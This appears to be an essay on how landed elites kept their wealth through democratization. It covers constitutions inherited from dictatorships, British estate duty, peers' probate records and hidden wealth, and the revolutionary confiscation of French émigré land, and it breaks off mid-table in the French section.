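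Boix also predicted that elites would block democracy where inequality was high, because the voters there would want to take the most. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, whose 2016 study covers transitions since the 1970s, found little support for this. Many of the transitions they studied came from splits and bargains within the elite. Even where mass protest forced a change of regime, inequality mattered very little compared with repression, the protesters' ability to organize and recent economic performance. This counts against Boix's account of when elites concede, but it does little to weaken his point about mobile capital.

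### Constitutions written by the outgoing elite

An elite can usually secure a constitution that protects its property only if it leaves power on its own terms, since it can then write the rules under which its successors will govern. It may create an upper house that voters do not elect directly, draw up electoral rules that favour conservative parties, or give a court the power to ban parties. It can then require a supermajority to change any of this. These rules can protect property without mentioning it, because they make it hard for a majority to pass laws of any kind.

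Albertus and Menaldo counted 122 transitions from dictatorship to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 per cent, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. The share rose from 55 per cent (18 of 33) before 1950 to about 70 per cent afterwards.

Of those 80 democracies, 26 later annulled the constitution, 21 of them within five years, going by the dates in Albertus and Menaldo's list. The safeguard did not succeed in all of the other 54, since some of those democracies soon collapsed. Argentina accounts for five of the 80 because it kept returning to dictatorship.

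The count is also a rough measure of how often elites protected their wealth. It includes Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia around 1990, although their Communist constitutions were not written to defend private fortunes. Sweden's entry refers to a constitution of 1809, a century older than its democracy. But the count leaves out constitutions that old and new rulers drafted together in the first year of democracy. Albertus and Menaldo consider this cautious, because it classifies some constitutions that the old elite influenced as democratic.

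Albertus and Menaldo (2013) tested whether the rules made a difference, using a panel of countries from 1972 to 2008. Democracy was associated with more redistribution only where the elite had been weak during the transition, for instance because it faced a revolution, or where the new democracy wrote its own constitution. The result held for spending on education, health and housing, for spending on welfare and social insurance, and for taxes on income, profits and capital gains.

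In their 2018 book, Albertus and Menaldo estimated the size of the differences by comparing each country with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all countries in a given year. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of national income.

| | Inherited constitution, compared with other democracies | Other democracies, compared with dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Total government spending | −1.78 | +0.88 |
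| Social spending | −0.51 | +0.28 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | −0.58 | +0.22 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The right-hand column has the more surprising result. Democracy did not detectably raise the taxes that fall most heavily on the rich, even where the old elite had not written the constitution. The average elite in these decades seems to have faced little risk of higher taxes, whether or not it had written the constitution. But averages are little guide to rare disasters, and none of these measures would record the seizure of an estate.

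Albertus and Menaldo also conclude that the old elite does at least as well under a constitution it designed as it did under dictatorship, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their main estimate, taxes on income, profits and capital gains are 0.36 points lower under such a constitution than under dictatorship. When they adjust for the type of dictatorship that preceded it, taxes are 0.39 points higher, but this estimate is too imprecise to establish a difference in either direction.

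A more basic objection is that an elite strong enough to dictate a constitution may have been strong enough to protect itself without one. The comparison with other democracies still holds after adjusting for the previous regime and the number of political parties, and the 2013 article also uses instrumental variables. Neither method can fully account for an elite's money, connections and friends in the army.

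### Chile and Sweden

Chile shows how detailed such protection can be. General Augusto Pinochet, who overthrew Allende in 1973, introduced a new constitution in 1980, and Chile returned to democracy under it in 1990. The constitution provided for appointed senators, gave the armed forces wide autonomy, banned parties of the far left and required supermajorities in both chambers for amendments.

The electoral system was a less obvious safeguard. Each district elected two members, and a list won both seats only if it received at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. If the left won 60 per cent of the vote in a district and the right won 35 per cent, each received one seat. With little more than a third of the vote, the right could therefore hold half the seats, enough to block any change that needed a supermajority.

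Chilean politicians first made large cuts to these protections in 2005, the year before Pinochet died. Albertus and Menaldo found that in other countries too, constitutions of this kind are more likely to change after the old guard has died, especially if an economic slump or a shift in foreign trade has strengthened its rivals. This pattern fits Chile better than it fits the dozen countries that annulled an inherited constitution within two years. Chilean voters rejected proposed replacements for the 1980 constitution in 2022 and 2023, so a much-amended version of it remained in force many years after Pinochet's death.

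Sweden's elite faced no revolution. By Albertus and Menaldo's account, it granted wider political rights in the early twentieth century partly to make conscription more acceptable. It kept some restrictions on the vote and an upper chamber that voters elected only indirectly. It also adopted proportional representation so that conservative parties would keep seats even after their supporters became a minority. These protections weakened around 1921 and again in the early 1930s, when the Social Democrats began to dominate politics, but the upper chamber survived until 1970. Albertus and Menaldo argue that Sweden became exceptionally equal only then, and that its level of equality had previously been closer to Germany's or France's than to Denmark's.

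Sweden's upper chamber probably deserves less credit than it has been given for protecting the old elite's property. The Social Democrats built a welfare state for nearly forty years while the chamber still existed, and from the 1940s they usually held a majority in it. By then, a chamber the old elite had kept for its own protection was helping its opponents stay in office, which shows how hard it is for an elite to predict who will benefit from its rules in the distant future.

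### Power that outlasts office

An old elite may not need favourable rules if it keeps enough de facto power. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (2006), a working paper version of an article published in 2008, Acemoglu and Robinson model a contest over the labour market between landowners, who want to hold wages down, and workers, who want competitive wages. Democracy gives the workers an advantage in each round. The landowners can respond by spending more on lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries, and they find it easier to act together because there are few of them.

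In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, landowners spend enough to cancel out the advantage that democracy gives workers. If that advantage equals ten units of the landowners' spending, they spend ten units more and are as likely as before to get the labour market they want. Adding the assumption that political institutions are harder to change than economic ones produces what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy favours the old elite. Low wages enforced by law or violence can then be more likely under democracy than under dictatorship.

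The Civil War ended slavery in the American South, and the planters lost the people they had held as property. But large plantations with poorly paid and uneducated workers continued until the middle of the twentieth century. Landowners and their allies kept this system going, and protected much of the planters' income from land, by restricting workers' movement, taking the vote away from Black citizens, and using intimidation and lynching.

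This safeguard fails if a reform removes the elite itself or the source of its income. Acemoglu and Robinson limit their argument to changes that leave both in place, so it gives little reason to expect nobles to keep their property in a revolution. The safeguard can also fail gradually if factories compete with plantations for workers, because landowners then gain less from holding wages down and have less reason to pay for political control. The elite fully offsets its losses only in a special case. When democratic institutions can restrain private armies and the buying of politicians, it recovers only part of what it lost.

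A political party can protect an elite's property peacefully. Daniel Ziblatt's *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) compares Britain with Germany. In the late nineteenth century, British Conservatives built a mass party with local branches and professional agents, and attracted many working-class voters by appealing to religion and empire. Wealthy families who lost one election could expect to win another, so they had less need to rely on their opponents' goodwill. German conservatives depended more on state officials, pressure on rural voters and outside interest groups. Their party was weak when Germany became a democracy in 1919, and radicals later took it over. Many German conservatives came to support the destruction of that democracy.

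The comparison explains attitudes to democracy better than it explains the fate of property. German landowners kept most of their estates under the elected governments of the 1920s. Landowners in the east lost theirs after 1945 because of the Soviet occupation and redrawn borders. British elites may also have been able to build a moderate party because they already felt secure, and two countries are too few to rule this out. A party that needs millions of poorer voters must also offer them something, so its leaders may raise the taxes that their richest supporters hoped to avoid.

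Where parties and courts offer no protection, the old elite may hope that the army will overthrow a government that goes too far. This threat restrains the new rulers only if they believe it and also believe that moderation would prevent a coup. If they start to replace the generals, the old elite will soon lose the ability to carry out the threat, and by Powell's reasoning that is when it has the strongest motive to attempt a coup.

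The threat of a coup did not deter Chile's government, which had taken a great deal of property before a coup removed it. Soldiers also do not always side with the rich. The officers who took power in Egypt in 1952 redistributed land, as did Peru's military government around 1970.

### Owners who fear the state more than the poor

*Inequality and Democratization* (2014), by Ben Ansell and David Samuels, argues that people with new wealth, such as merchants and industrialists, have more to fear from a narrow ruling group that can seize their property than from the poor, who may never organize effectively. All the safeguards described above assume instead that voters are the main threat. In Ansell and Samuels's account, the newly wealthy press for a wider share in government to restrain the state. Their main example is nineteenth-century England, where newly rich townspeople confronted a landed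 aristocracy. In their data on many countries, higher income inequality, which they treat as a sign of a rising middle class, made democracy more likely, while concentrated landownership made it less likely.

Albertus and Menaldo also reject the idea that dictators serve the rich faithfully. Half of the dictators since the Second World War held power for less than two years, and a new dictator may want to ruin his predecessor's business allies. This risk makes owners more willing to concede democracy. If an owner expects to keep only 50 of his 100 under the existing regime because a dictator might seize his property, he will accept up to a 44 per cent chance of betrayal by a democracy, twice the risk that the strong elite would accept.

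Ansell and Samuels's argument has weaknesses as an account of how old elites behave. Income inequality is only an indirect sign of a rising middle class, because it can also grow when an established elite becomes richer. The theory also mainly explains why newcomers, whom the state has been threatening, demand power. The landowners who already hold power have not faced that threat and must still decide whether to give way. The newcomers' sympathy for democracy could also be limited, as the 35 years between Britain's first two Reform Acts suggest.

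Even so, the theory includes a threat from other rich people, which is easy to miss when society is divided only into rich and poor. In Albertus and Menaldo's account, the people who undo an old elite's constitution are usually rich people who were left out of the original deal and join forces with the wider public. They own property themselves, so they have little interest in a general attack on it, but they want to end the old elite's monopolies, tariffs and government contracts. An elite that draws much of its income from such privileges can therefore lose heavily even if it keeps all its land.

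## Britain: political power given up in steps, wealth largely kept

Britain's landed class consisted of hereditary peers, who held titles such as duke or baron and sat in the House of Lords, and gentry, who owned estates but had no peerage. In the 1870s a little over 4,000 of these families owned more than half of England and Wales. They lost control of Parliament in stages between 1832 and 2026, but after each loss they usually kept some means of defending their property.

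### How landowners lost control of Parliament

The Reform Act of 1832 left landowners in charge. It abolished dozens of small constituencies, many of which a single landowner controlled, and gave their seats to counties and growing towns. But landowners and their relatives still filled most of the House of Commons, and the House of Lords could reject any bill. The Act may even have strengthened landowners in the counties, because it gave the vote to tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. Voting was public, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted and evict those who displeased him.

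The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working-class men, but mainly in the towns. The secret ballot followed in 1872, and in 1884 farm labourers and rural miners got the vote on the same terms as townsmen. The peers held up the 1884 bill until the Liberal government agreed to redraw the constituencies, and the new map gave the Conservatives safe seats in the suburbs. Landowners lost their majority in the Commons around this time. In 1889 elected councils took over county government from magistrates, most of whom were landowners. The Lords' veto was now the main legal safeguard of landed property.

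The peers lost that veto after using it against a budget. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed new taxes on land and high incomes. The Lords rejected them, although by long custom they left taxation to the Commons. The Liberals stayed in office after two elections in 1910 and got the king to promise to create enough new peers to outvote the old ones. The Lords then gave way and passed the Parliament Act 1911 by 131 votes to 114. From then on they could delay a tax bill for only a month and most other bills for about two years. A 1949 law cut the two years to one.

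In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, raising the electorate from under 8 million to about 21 million. Most of these voters owned very little, and the peers could no longer stop them from taxing land. Landowners still had de facto power, above all through the mass Conservative Party that Ziblatt describes. The party was in government for all but about three years between the two world wars.

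The House of Lords Act 1999 removed more than 600 hereditary peers, according to the UK government's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords*, but let 92 stay as part of a compromise. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Irvine, called the compromise "binding in honour" until a fuller reform replaced it. No fuller reform had come by 2024, when a new Labour government introduced a bill to remove the 92. It had promised voters that it would, and it was bound only in honour to a compromise that other ministers had made.

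The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* came into force on 29 April 2026. It removes the 1999 exception that let some hereditary peers keep their seats, and it ends the Lords' role in deciding who has inherited a peerage, but it takes no title or property from anyone. When the bill finished its last stage in March, the House of Lords Library counted 85 hereditary members, all men, of whom 44 were Conservatives. After talks with the opposition, the government agreed to offer extra life peerages, which carry a seat but cannot be inherited. Of the 85 members, 29 received one and so kept a place in Parliament.

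### Taxes on land and inheritance

Estate duty, a tax on property left at death, began in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent on fortunes above £1 million. The table shows how the top rate rose and what it would cost a family per year, on average, to pay that rate on its whole fortune once every thirty years.

| Date | Top rate | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 8% | 0.3% |
| 1914 | 20% | 0.7% |
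| 1920 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 65% | 3.4% |
| 1950 | 80% | 5.2% |
| 1988 onwards | 40% | 1.7% |

A fortune that earned 4 per cent a year, after income tax and the family's spending, would have kept growing under the estate duty rates of 1920 but shrunk under those of 1950. The big increases in the duty all came after the Lords lost their veto over taxes, though the cost of two world wars also contributed.

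Lloyd George's budget, which passed in 1910, also taxed increases in the value of land, so the state had to value every property in the country. Officials filled more than 95,000 field books with the results. But Short (1986) records in *Landownership in Edwardian England and Wales* that the legislation did not survive the coalition government that followed the First World War. Lloyd George was prime minister of that coalition but depended on Conservative votes.

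Before the First World War, Lloyd George planned to go further with a "Land Campaign" that proposed a Ministry of Land and intensive development of the countryside. According to an essay in Reviews in History, the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner think the campaign was about to bring him a political triumph in 1914. The war ended it, so landowners escaped the most serious organized threat to their position partly through luck.

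Income tax probably took more from the rich than estate duty did. *Hidden Wealth* (Cummins 2019) simulates a fortune of £1 billion in 1920 that earns the average return on capital until 1992, with its owners spending nothing. Without wars or taxes, it grows to £223 billion. Wartime losses reduce that to £59 billion, adding income tax at the top rate reduces it to £0.87 billion, and adding inheritance taxes reduces it to £0.18 billion. Income tax has such a large effect in the simulation because it was paid every year, while estate duty was paid only once a generation.

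The simulation assumes that nobody avoids tax, but rich families had several ways to do so. A landowner could give his estate to his heir before he died, and under the law of 1894 the gift escaped duty if he survived for a year. Later governments lengthened this period to three years, then five, then seven. He could also put assets into a discretionary trust, in which trustees decide which family members receive the income. Since no member owned a fixed share, for many years nothing became taxable when one of them died. From 1949 the rate of duty on farmland was 45 per cent lower, so an 80 per cent rate became 44 per cent.

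These methods did not protect every estate. Cummins calculates that the estate of the second Duke of Westminster, who died in 1953, owed £84.5 million in 2015 prices, or 80 per cent of its value. His family, the Grosvenors, later put most of its fortune into trusts.

Today's inheritance tax is milder. The rate is 40 per cent, and gifts are free of tax if the giver lives another seven years. Owners of historic houses and works of art can postpone the tax in return for giving the public access. In 1992 Parliament exempted qualifying farmland completely, and in 1995 it extended the exemption to newly let land, which helped large estates that rented out their farms.

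Since 6 April 2026, only the first £2.5 million of a person's farm and business property has qualified for full relief. The rest gets half relief, so it is taxed at 20 per cent. An owner who dies with farmland worth £50 million now leaves a bill of about £9.5 million, or 19 per cent. Spread over thirty years, that costs the family about 0.7 per cent a year, as the top rate did on the eve of the First World War. The change is still a sharp increase for families that have planned around full exemption since 1992.

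### Did a quarter of England change hands?

Much aristocratic land was held under family settlements, which gave the current holder the income but did not let him freely sell the estate. The Settled Land Act of 1882 gave him the power to sell. The proceeds still belonged to the settlement, but he could choose to invest them in shares or bonds instead of more land.

Many landowners sold land around the end of the First World War. In 1921 the Estates Gazette announced that a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands*, a study of these sales, estimates that this figure, if accurate, would mean 6 to 8 million acres were transferred, the most since Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries. The figure has become standard in accounts of aristocratic decline.

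England and Wales cover about 37 million acres, so 6 to 8 million acres is 16 to 22 per cent of the total, which is less than a quarter. Only the upper figure, 8 million, is a quarter of England alone. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* gives about 6 million acres as the accepted estimate, but for the twelve years from 1910 to 1921 rather than four, and notes that Beckett and Turner have questioned it.

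According to a 1919 article in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, officially reported land sales rose from £3.6 million in 1915 to £11.4 million in 1918. If an acre sold for £25, the 1918 sales amounted to about 450,000 acres, or 1.2 per cent of England and Wales. For a quarter of the land to be sold in four years, sales would have had to be more than five times as high every year. Sales did grow after 1918, and the official total left out private deals between landlords and their tenants, which were common. One firm described in the same article offered over half a million acres in the first six months of 1919. A very large amount of land clearly changed hands, but there is little basis for saying that it reached a quarter.

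Many landlords kept their wealth when they sold their land because they sold near the top of the market. The buyers were mostly the farmers who already rented the land, and they paid high prices because the government guaranteed the price of grain until 1921. F. M. L. Thompson, a leading historian of landed society, estimates that land in the 1920s yielded about 3 per cent a year and securities 7 or 8 per cent. A family that sold land for £100,000 and bought securities could therefore raise its annual income from £3,000 to at least £7,000, though it gave up its tenants and its standing in the county.

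### What the peers left when they died

Historians long described this period as one of economic collapse. Thompson's *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) reports that farm incomes on many estates fell by as much as half in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878. In *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), David Cannadine argued that landed families were a failing and fragmenting class from the late 1870s to the late 1930s. But he also noted that a few grandees remained extraordinarily rich, and in 1989 Thompson joked that the landed aristocracy had performed "an astonishing vanishing trick", leading people to believe wrongly that it had been wiped out.

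Much of their evidence came from the letters and accounts of particular families, usually the grander ones. Bond and Morton (2022), in *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, looked for the probate value (the officially recorded value of what a person owned at death) of every hereditary peer who died in those years. They found records for 3,074 of 4,014 peers, with an average estate of £11.9 million in 2018 pounds. The median peer was a millionaire in every decade. Some of the missing 940 had their property in Scotland, Ireland or abroad, or in trusts, and some may have had too little to need probate. If all 940 had died with nothing, the average would still be £9.1 million.

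Because there are only about 19 estates a year, a single great fortune can greatly change the annual average. It ranged from under £1.5 million in 1971 to £70.5 million in 2016, the year the sixth Duke of Westminster died. Averages over longer periods are more useful. In The Conversation, Bond and Morton report a mean of over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

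In absolute terms, the average peer's fortune has recovered to about three-quarters of its peak. But output per person in Britain grew roughly fivefold over the same century, so relative to that output, the average fortune is only about 15 per cent of what it was.

Bond and Morton found that the wealth peers left at death rose during the farm depression, even though farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value between the 1870s and the early 1900s. In their 2022 article, they dated the serious decline in peers' wealth from the Second World War. When they later arranged the same records by the year each peer inherited his title, the decline began around 1920. Most of the difference comes from this change in method, because a peer who inherited in 1920 might not die until 1950. The decline also took longer to appear because the Crown was giving peerages to businessmen much richer than the old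 landed peers, which raised the average between the wars.

The average estate was nearly £10 million smaller for peers who inherited just after the top rate of estate duty doubled in 1920 than for those who inherited just before. Bond and Morton at first take this as a sign that the tax caused most of the decline, but the comparison can't isolate estate duty because the later heirs also tended to live further into the era of high income tax. Once they account for the falling share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent, the tax rate when a peer inherited no longer has a detectable effect on the size of his estate. The rate when he died still has an effect in most versions of their model, which suggests that peers were moving property out of their estates before death.

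Bond and Morton's most important result is that in most years the average peer left several times the average wealth of the richest 1 per cent, and that this ratio did not fall over time. Peers lost ground because all large fortunes did. This contradicts the idea that aristocrats were too attached to land and old-fashioned values to survive in a modern economy. However, one of the two measures Bond and Morton use suggests that peers' wealth may have fallen somewhat faster than that of the rich in general.

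### Wealth that probate leaves out

Probate values leave out trusts and gifts made during life. Before 1926 they also left out settled land, and Bond and Morton exclude it after that date too, to keep their figures comparable over time. This weakens their finding about the farm depression. If most of a peer's land was settled, a collapse in land prices would hardly affect his probate value. Bond and Morton reply that income from settled land became the holder's personal wealth, so a long collapse should eventually have shown up in probate values. That is reasonable, but the effect would have been delayed and much smaller.

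In his study of the gentry, Rothery found separate values for the settled and unsettled property of twelve landowners in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1926 and 1935. Together they left 82 per cent of their wealth in settlements, which a measure like Bond and Morton's would have missed.

Rothery also examined the unsettled wealth of 250 gentry landowners who died between 1870 and 1935. They left about £78,000 on average, and he found no general decline. Wealth was highest among those who died between 1910 and 1919, and he suggests tentatively that land sales had turned settled estates into personal fortunes. If so, part of the rise came from a change in the legal form of their wealth. He chose families with published genealogies, so his sample may also have favoured families that lasted.

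The amount that families deliberately kept out of probate is harder to estimate. Cummins's method is to work out how much a family should have had if it had kept its inheritance, and to compare that with what its members declared. He follows rare surnames, each held by fewer than 100 people in the census of 1881, because people who share such a name are probably related. Estate duty was low before 1920, so he takes wealth declared between 1892 and 1920 as roughly accurate. If a family's estates in those 28 years add up to W, the amount he expects its members to leave in a later year t is

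expected wealth = (W / 28) × (1 + r₁₉₂₀)(1 + r₁₉₂₁) … (1 + rₜ₋₁)

where r is each year's return on capital after income tax. He reduces this for losses in the Second World War and subtracts both what the family declared and the inheritance tax it had already paid. Whatever is still missing counts as hidden.

One aristocratic family, which Cummins does not name, had 39 members in 1881. Four of them left a total of £12.4 million, in 2015 pounds, between 1892 and 1920, or about £440,000 a year. From this he calculates that the estates the family declared from 1980 to 1992 were more than £3 million, or about 94 per cent, below what he expected it to have inherited.

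A single family may have lost its money, so the results for larger groups are more convincing. Cummins estimates that the 1,500 richest of these families should have left £2.97 billion in the 1970s. They declared £0.96 billion, and tax they had paid explains another £1.05 billion. The remaining £0.95 billion, or 32 per cent, is unaccounted for.

"Hidden" is a misleading word for some of this wealth, which includes legal trusts, gifts and donations to charity as well as tax evasion. It could also include money that heirs spent or lost, because Cummins assumes that other heirs earned enough to make up for it. He also selects families for having been rich in one period, so some of them would look poorer in the next whatever they did. His figures for the First World War show this effect. The declared wealth of the richest families fell by 57 per cent, while that of the poorest group rose ninefold,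 which can hardly be a consequence of the war.

The timing supports his explanation, though. From 1920 to 1940 the richest families declared about as much wealth as he expected, and a lasting gap opened only after 1950, when estate duty was close to its peak. Families with more missing wealth were also more likely to appear in leaked lists of offshore accounts, live in expensive postcodes and send children to Oxford and Cambridge, even when he compared them with families that had declared similar amounts.

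Estimates of how much inherited wealth English dynasties hid have changed between versions of the research, from 20 to 32 per cent in 2019 to around 20 per cent in a 2021 paper by Cummins and about 35 per cent in Cummins's *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016* (2022). The 2022 paper finds £8.9 billion missing from 9,077 families, or just under £1 million each. LSE's *English dynasties hiding 35 per cent of inherited wealth* (2022) describes the families as probably representative of the richest 1 per cent. They are not all aristocrats, so nobody knows whether old landed families hid more than others.

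Even on the highest estimate, the decline of the rich was at least partly real. Cummins calculates that hidden wealth accounts for at least 28 per cent of the recorded fall in the top 1 per cent's share of wealth. If the true figure is near that minimum, more than two-thirds of the fall was real.

### How much land they still own

Guy Shrubsole's *Who Owns England?* (2019) gives the best-known current estimate, that the aristocracy and gentry own about 30 per cent of England. That is a large fall from the 1870s, though the figures for the two dates cover slightly different areas and sets of families.

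The 30 per cent estimate could be much too high or much too low. About 17 per cent of England and Wales was missing from the Land Registry when Shrubsole wrote. The registry mostly records land when it is sold or mortgaged, so estates that have stayed in one family for centuries are especially likely to be missing. But "gentry" is a loose category that can include recent buyers. According to the New Statesman, Shrubsole's overall pattern broadly agrees with estimates from the 1970s and from Kevin Cahill's *Who Owns Britain*, except on public land. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because none of these writers had a complete register.

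These families' share of the land is also much larger than their share of the wealth. Thirty per cent of England is about 9.7 million acres, which at a farmland price of £10,000 an acre would be worth some £97 billion, or around 0.7 per cent of all household wealth in Britain. The true total is higher, because most of the value of British land is now in towns, where a few families, such as the Grosvenors in London, still have large estates, and because rural owners can make a great deal when a council allows building on their fields. But it is still far below 30 per cent of the country's wealth.

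Large estates generally lasted longer than small ones, but many still broke up. The historian John Beckett found that about half of the families that had owned large estates in 1880 still had all or much of their core estate in 1980. Of the rest, some had sold at a good price and invested the money, while others had sunk into the middle class.

### Why so much of the wealth survived

The Lords' veto protected landed property while it lasted. It helped to block land reform for most of the nineteenth century, and taxes on large fortunes rose steeply only after the veto had gone. But Bond and Morton's evidence suggests that peers kept their wealth in the twentieth century about as well as other rich people did, so seats in the Lords apparently gave them no lasting advantage. The safeguards that mattered by then were probably ones that all large owners shared. Trusts and lifetime gifts reduced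 their taxes, and British governments normally paid for property they took. When Parliament nationalized coal royalties in 1938, for example, it paid the owners about £66 million.

Diversification helped at least as much. Many landowners had coal under their fields or owned land where towns were growing, and from the nineteenth century they also bought shares in railways and other companies. The Strodes, a minor gentry family in Devon that Rothery studied, sold land and bought more liquid investments at the end of the First World War. Landowners could do this because Britain had a large stock market and the law let them sell. An elite that owns only farmland cannot diversify in this way if its country offers little else to buy.

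Some of the wealth the peerage appeared to keep came from new members. Businessmen who became peers after the 1880s brought their own fortunes, so the peers of 1930 were partly a different set of people from those of 1830. Bond and Morton found that the gap in wealth between families with old and new titles later disappeared, as the newer families lost more. Marriage also brought in outside money. When the ninth Duke of Marlborough married the American heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt in 1895, he received railway stock worth $2.5 million, which rescued an estate deep in debt. But marriages on that scale were too rare to explain the fortunes of thousands of families.

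Allen (2009), in *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy*, argues that aristocrats were useful in public posts from about 1550 to 1880 because the Crown could trust them. The Crown could not easily check whether a distant general or tax official was honest, so it preferred men who had a lot to lose. Aristocrats put their wealth into what Allen calls hostage capital, such as a country estate and an expensive way of life, which was worth much less to a man whom the court and his neighbours had shut out. This differs from the usual view, which Panickssery describes in *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital* before presenting an alternative, that aristocrats held their posts through nepotism until reformers replaced them with a professional civil service.

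As communications and record-keeping improved in the nineteenth century, the state could monitor ordinary salaried officials, so it had less need of people who had a lot to lose if they served badly. On this theory, aristocrats left public office because the job had lost its value, and they were free to move their money into something more profitable. This fits the diversification of the late nineteenth century well, and it would mean that part of the aristocracy's exit required no bargain over property. The theory explains the army and the civil service better than Parliament, where peers fought hard to keep their veto in 1911. The evidence for it is also weak, because it rests largely on fitting facts that historians already knew, and several other theories fit them too.

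Britain also avoided the events that ended other aristocracies. In OPB's *End of an heir-a* (2026), the writer Eleanor Doughty points out that the English executed a king in 1649 but kept his peers, and that Britain never had an equivalent of the French Revolution. The gradual concessions to new voters may partly explain why no revolution came. A more clearly separate cause is that no foreign army occupied Britain in either world war, so its landowners were not expropriated like those in eastern Germany. Even within the United Kingdom, the outcome depended on the strength of the opposition. In Ireland, where tenants were far better organized, most landlords had sold their estates under state-financed purchase schemes by the early 1920s.

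## France: confiscation from nobles who fled, and compensation in 1825

French legislators abolished hereditary nobility in June 1790 but never passed a law confiscating land from people for being noble. They took feudal dues from everyone who held a lordship, land from the Church and the Crown, and estates from people who had emigrated or whom the courts had condemned to death. A noble who stayed in France and had no émigré in the family could lose his dues, tax privileges and title but keep all his land.

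### Feudal dues and Church land

Feudal dues were payments that a lord collected from people who held land within his lordship, even if they could sell that land or leave it to their children. They included a small yearly rent, a share of the crop and fees for using the lord's mill. In August 1789 the Constituent Assembly, the first revolutionary parliament, abolished some dues outright and allowed people to buy their way out of the rest with a lump sum, a process called *rachat*. In 1790 it set the price at 20 times the yearly payment for dues in money and 25 times for dues in kind. A peasant who owed 10 livres a year in money had to pay 200 livres to end the obligation.

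Even before the law changed, few peasants paid the redeemable dues. Bodinier (1991), in *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le département de l'Eure*, a study of one department in Normandy, reports that lords received hardly anything for them. In August 1792 legislators cancelled these dues unless the lord could produce the original title. On 17 July 1793 they cancelled the rest without compensation, less than four years after promising it.

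Dues made up less than a tenth of noble landowners' income in some regions and a third or more in others. Abolishing the dues also hurt non-noble merchants and manufacturers who had bought lordships.

The Church lost far more land than the nobles did. On 2 November 1789 the Assembly put Church property at the nation's disposal, mainly to pay the state's debts, and local governments began to auction it in December 1790. Finley, Franck and Johnson (2020) estimate in *The Effects of Land Redistribution* that the land sold made up about 6.5 per cent of French territory, in some 700,000 lots. Nobles with money could bid like anyone else. Church, Crown and émigré property together became known as national property, or *biens nationaux*.

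### How the state took an émigré's estate

As the first step, a law of April 1792 gave each municipality a month to list any local property whose owner it suspected of having emigrated. Officials made many mistakes, partly because a landowner who simply lived elsewhere could look like an émigré. Owners needed a long time to get off the list, and the state could seize their rents, or even sell their land, before they succeeded.

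At first the state only held émigrés' property and collected the income. In July 1792, with France at war and some émigrés serving in enemy armies, legislators decided in principle to sell it. A code adopted in spring 1793 declared émigrés legally dead, so everything they owned went to the Republic. It also cancelled any gifts they had made since 14 July 1789, so that they could not protect an estate by giving it away. In October 1793 legislators applied similar rules to people condemned to death.

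Callaway (2015), in *Revolutionizing Property*, points out that legislators wanted to punish émigrés by taking the most sacred thing they owned, but that doing so made property less sacred. Callaway found an example in the file of Louise-Perrine Chabannois, who had left France with her ten-year-old son. She was legally dead and he was too young to count as an émigré, so he was the heir to her mansion in Paris. A local official noted that the boy had no defender except the nation, which had already rented out the house.

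Many émigrés were young men who owned little but expected to inherit. In December 1793 the state seized their parents' property, and a law of April 1795 let it take an émigré's inheritance while the parents were still alive. Suppose a widow owned 100,000 livres and had two daughters at home and a son abroad. She kept 20,000 livres to live on. Officials divided the other 80,000 into four equal shares of 20,000, one each for the widow, the two daughters and the Republic, which took the son's place. The family kept 80 per cent of the property, though it might have to sell land to pay the Republic.

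Auctions of émigré land began in the Eure in October 1793. Buyers paid in instalments and could use assignats, paper money that the state had first issued against the value of Church land and then printed in huge quantities. Suppose a buyer bid 10,000 livres in early 1794 and paid a tenth at once, when assignats were worth about 40 per cent of their face value in coin. If he paid the rest in the summer of 1795, when they were worth about 3 per cent, the state received the equivalent of only 670 livres in coin for the land.

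### How many nobles left, and how much land they lost

Most émigrés were not noble. The historian Donald Greer, whose 1951 study is still the standard count, estimated that about 129,000 people emigrated. He classified almost 98,000 of them by social group and found about 16,400 nobles, or 17 per cent. If the same share held for all 129,000, about 22,000 nobles left. Officials put roughly 150,000 people on the national list of émigrés, according to *Napoleon, the Last Émigrés, and the Limits of Amnesty* (Carapella 2024).

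The great majority of nobles stayed in France. *Capital and Ideology* (Piketty, 2019) gives a figure of about 210,000 nobles in 1780, or 0.8 per cent of the population, which would mean that 8 to 10 per cent of them emigrated. The historian Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret thought there were only about 120,000 nobles, which would raise the proportion to between 14 and 18 per cent.

Many more families were at risk, because one absent son was enough to prompt a visit from officials. Bodinier estimates that emigration affected between a third and a half of noble families in the Eure. He lists 390 property owners among the émigrés and the condemned, about three-quarters of them noble. Almost all were men, and more than 150 were army officers. Only about twenty women left with their husbands.

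Finley and colleagues estimate that the state confiscated and sold land from émigrés and the condemned amounting to about 3.5 per cent of French territory. If nobles owned between a fifth and a quarter of the country, as they did in the Eure, this was at most 14 to 18 per cent of their land, since some of what was sold had belonged to commoners. Noble families also bought some of the land back.

### How noble families in the Eure defended their land

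Bodinier's study follows the sales in the Eure to their end and shows how much confiscated land noble families actually lost. The percentages in the table are shares of the land nobles owned before the Revolution. The figures for land seized and sold include a small amount that belonged to commoners.

| | Hectares | Share of nobles' original land |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by nobles before the Revolution | 125,000 | 100% |
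| Seized from émigrés and the condemned | 80,000 | 64% |
| Sold by the state | 23,370 | 19% |
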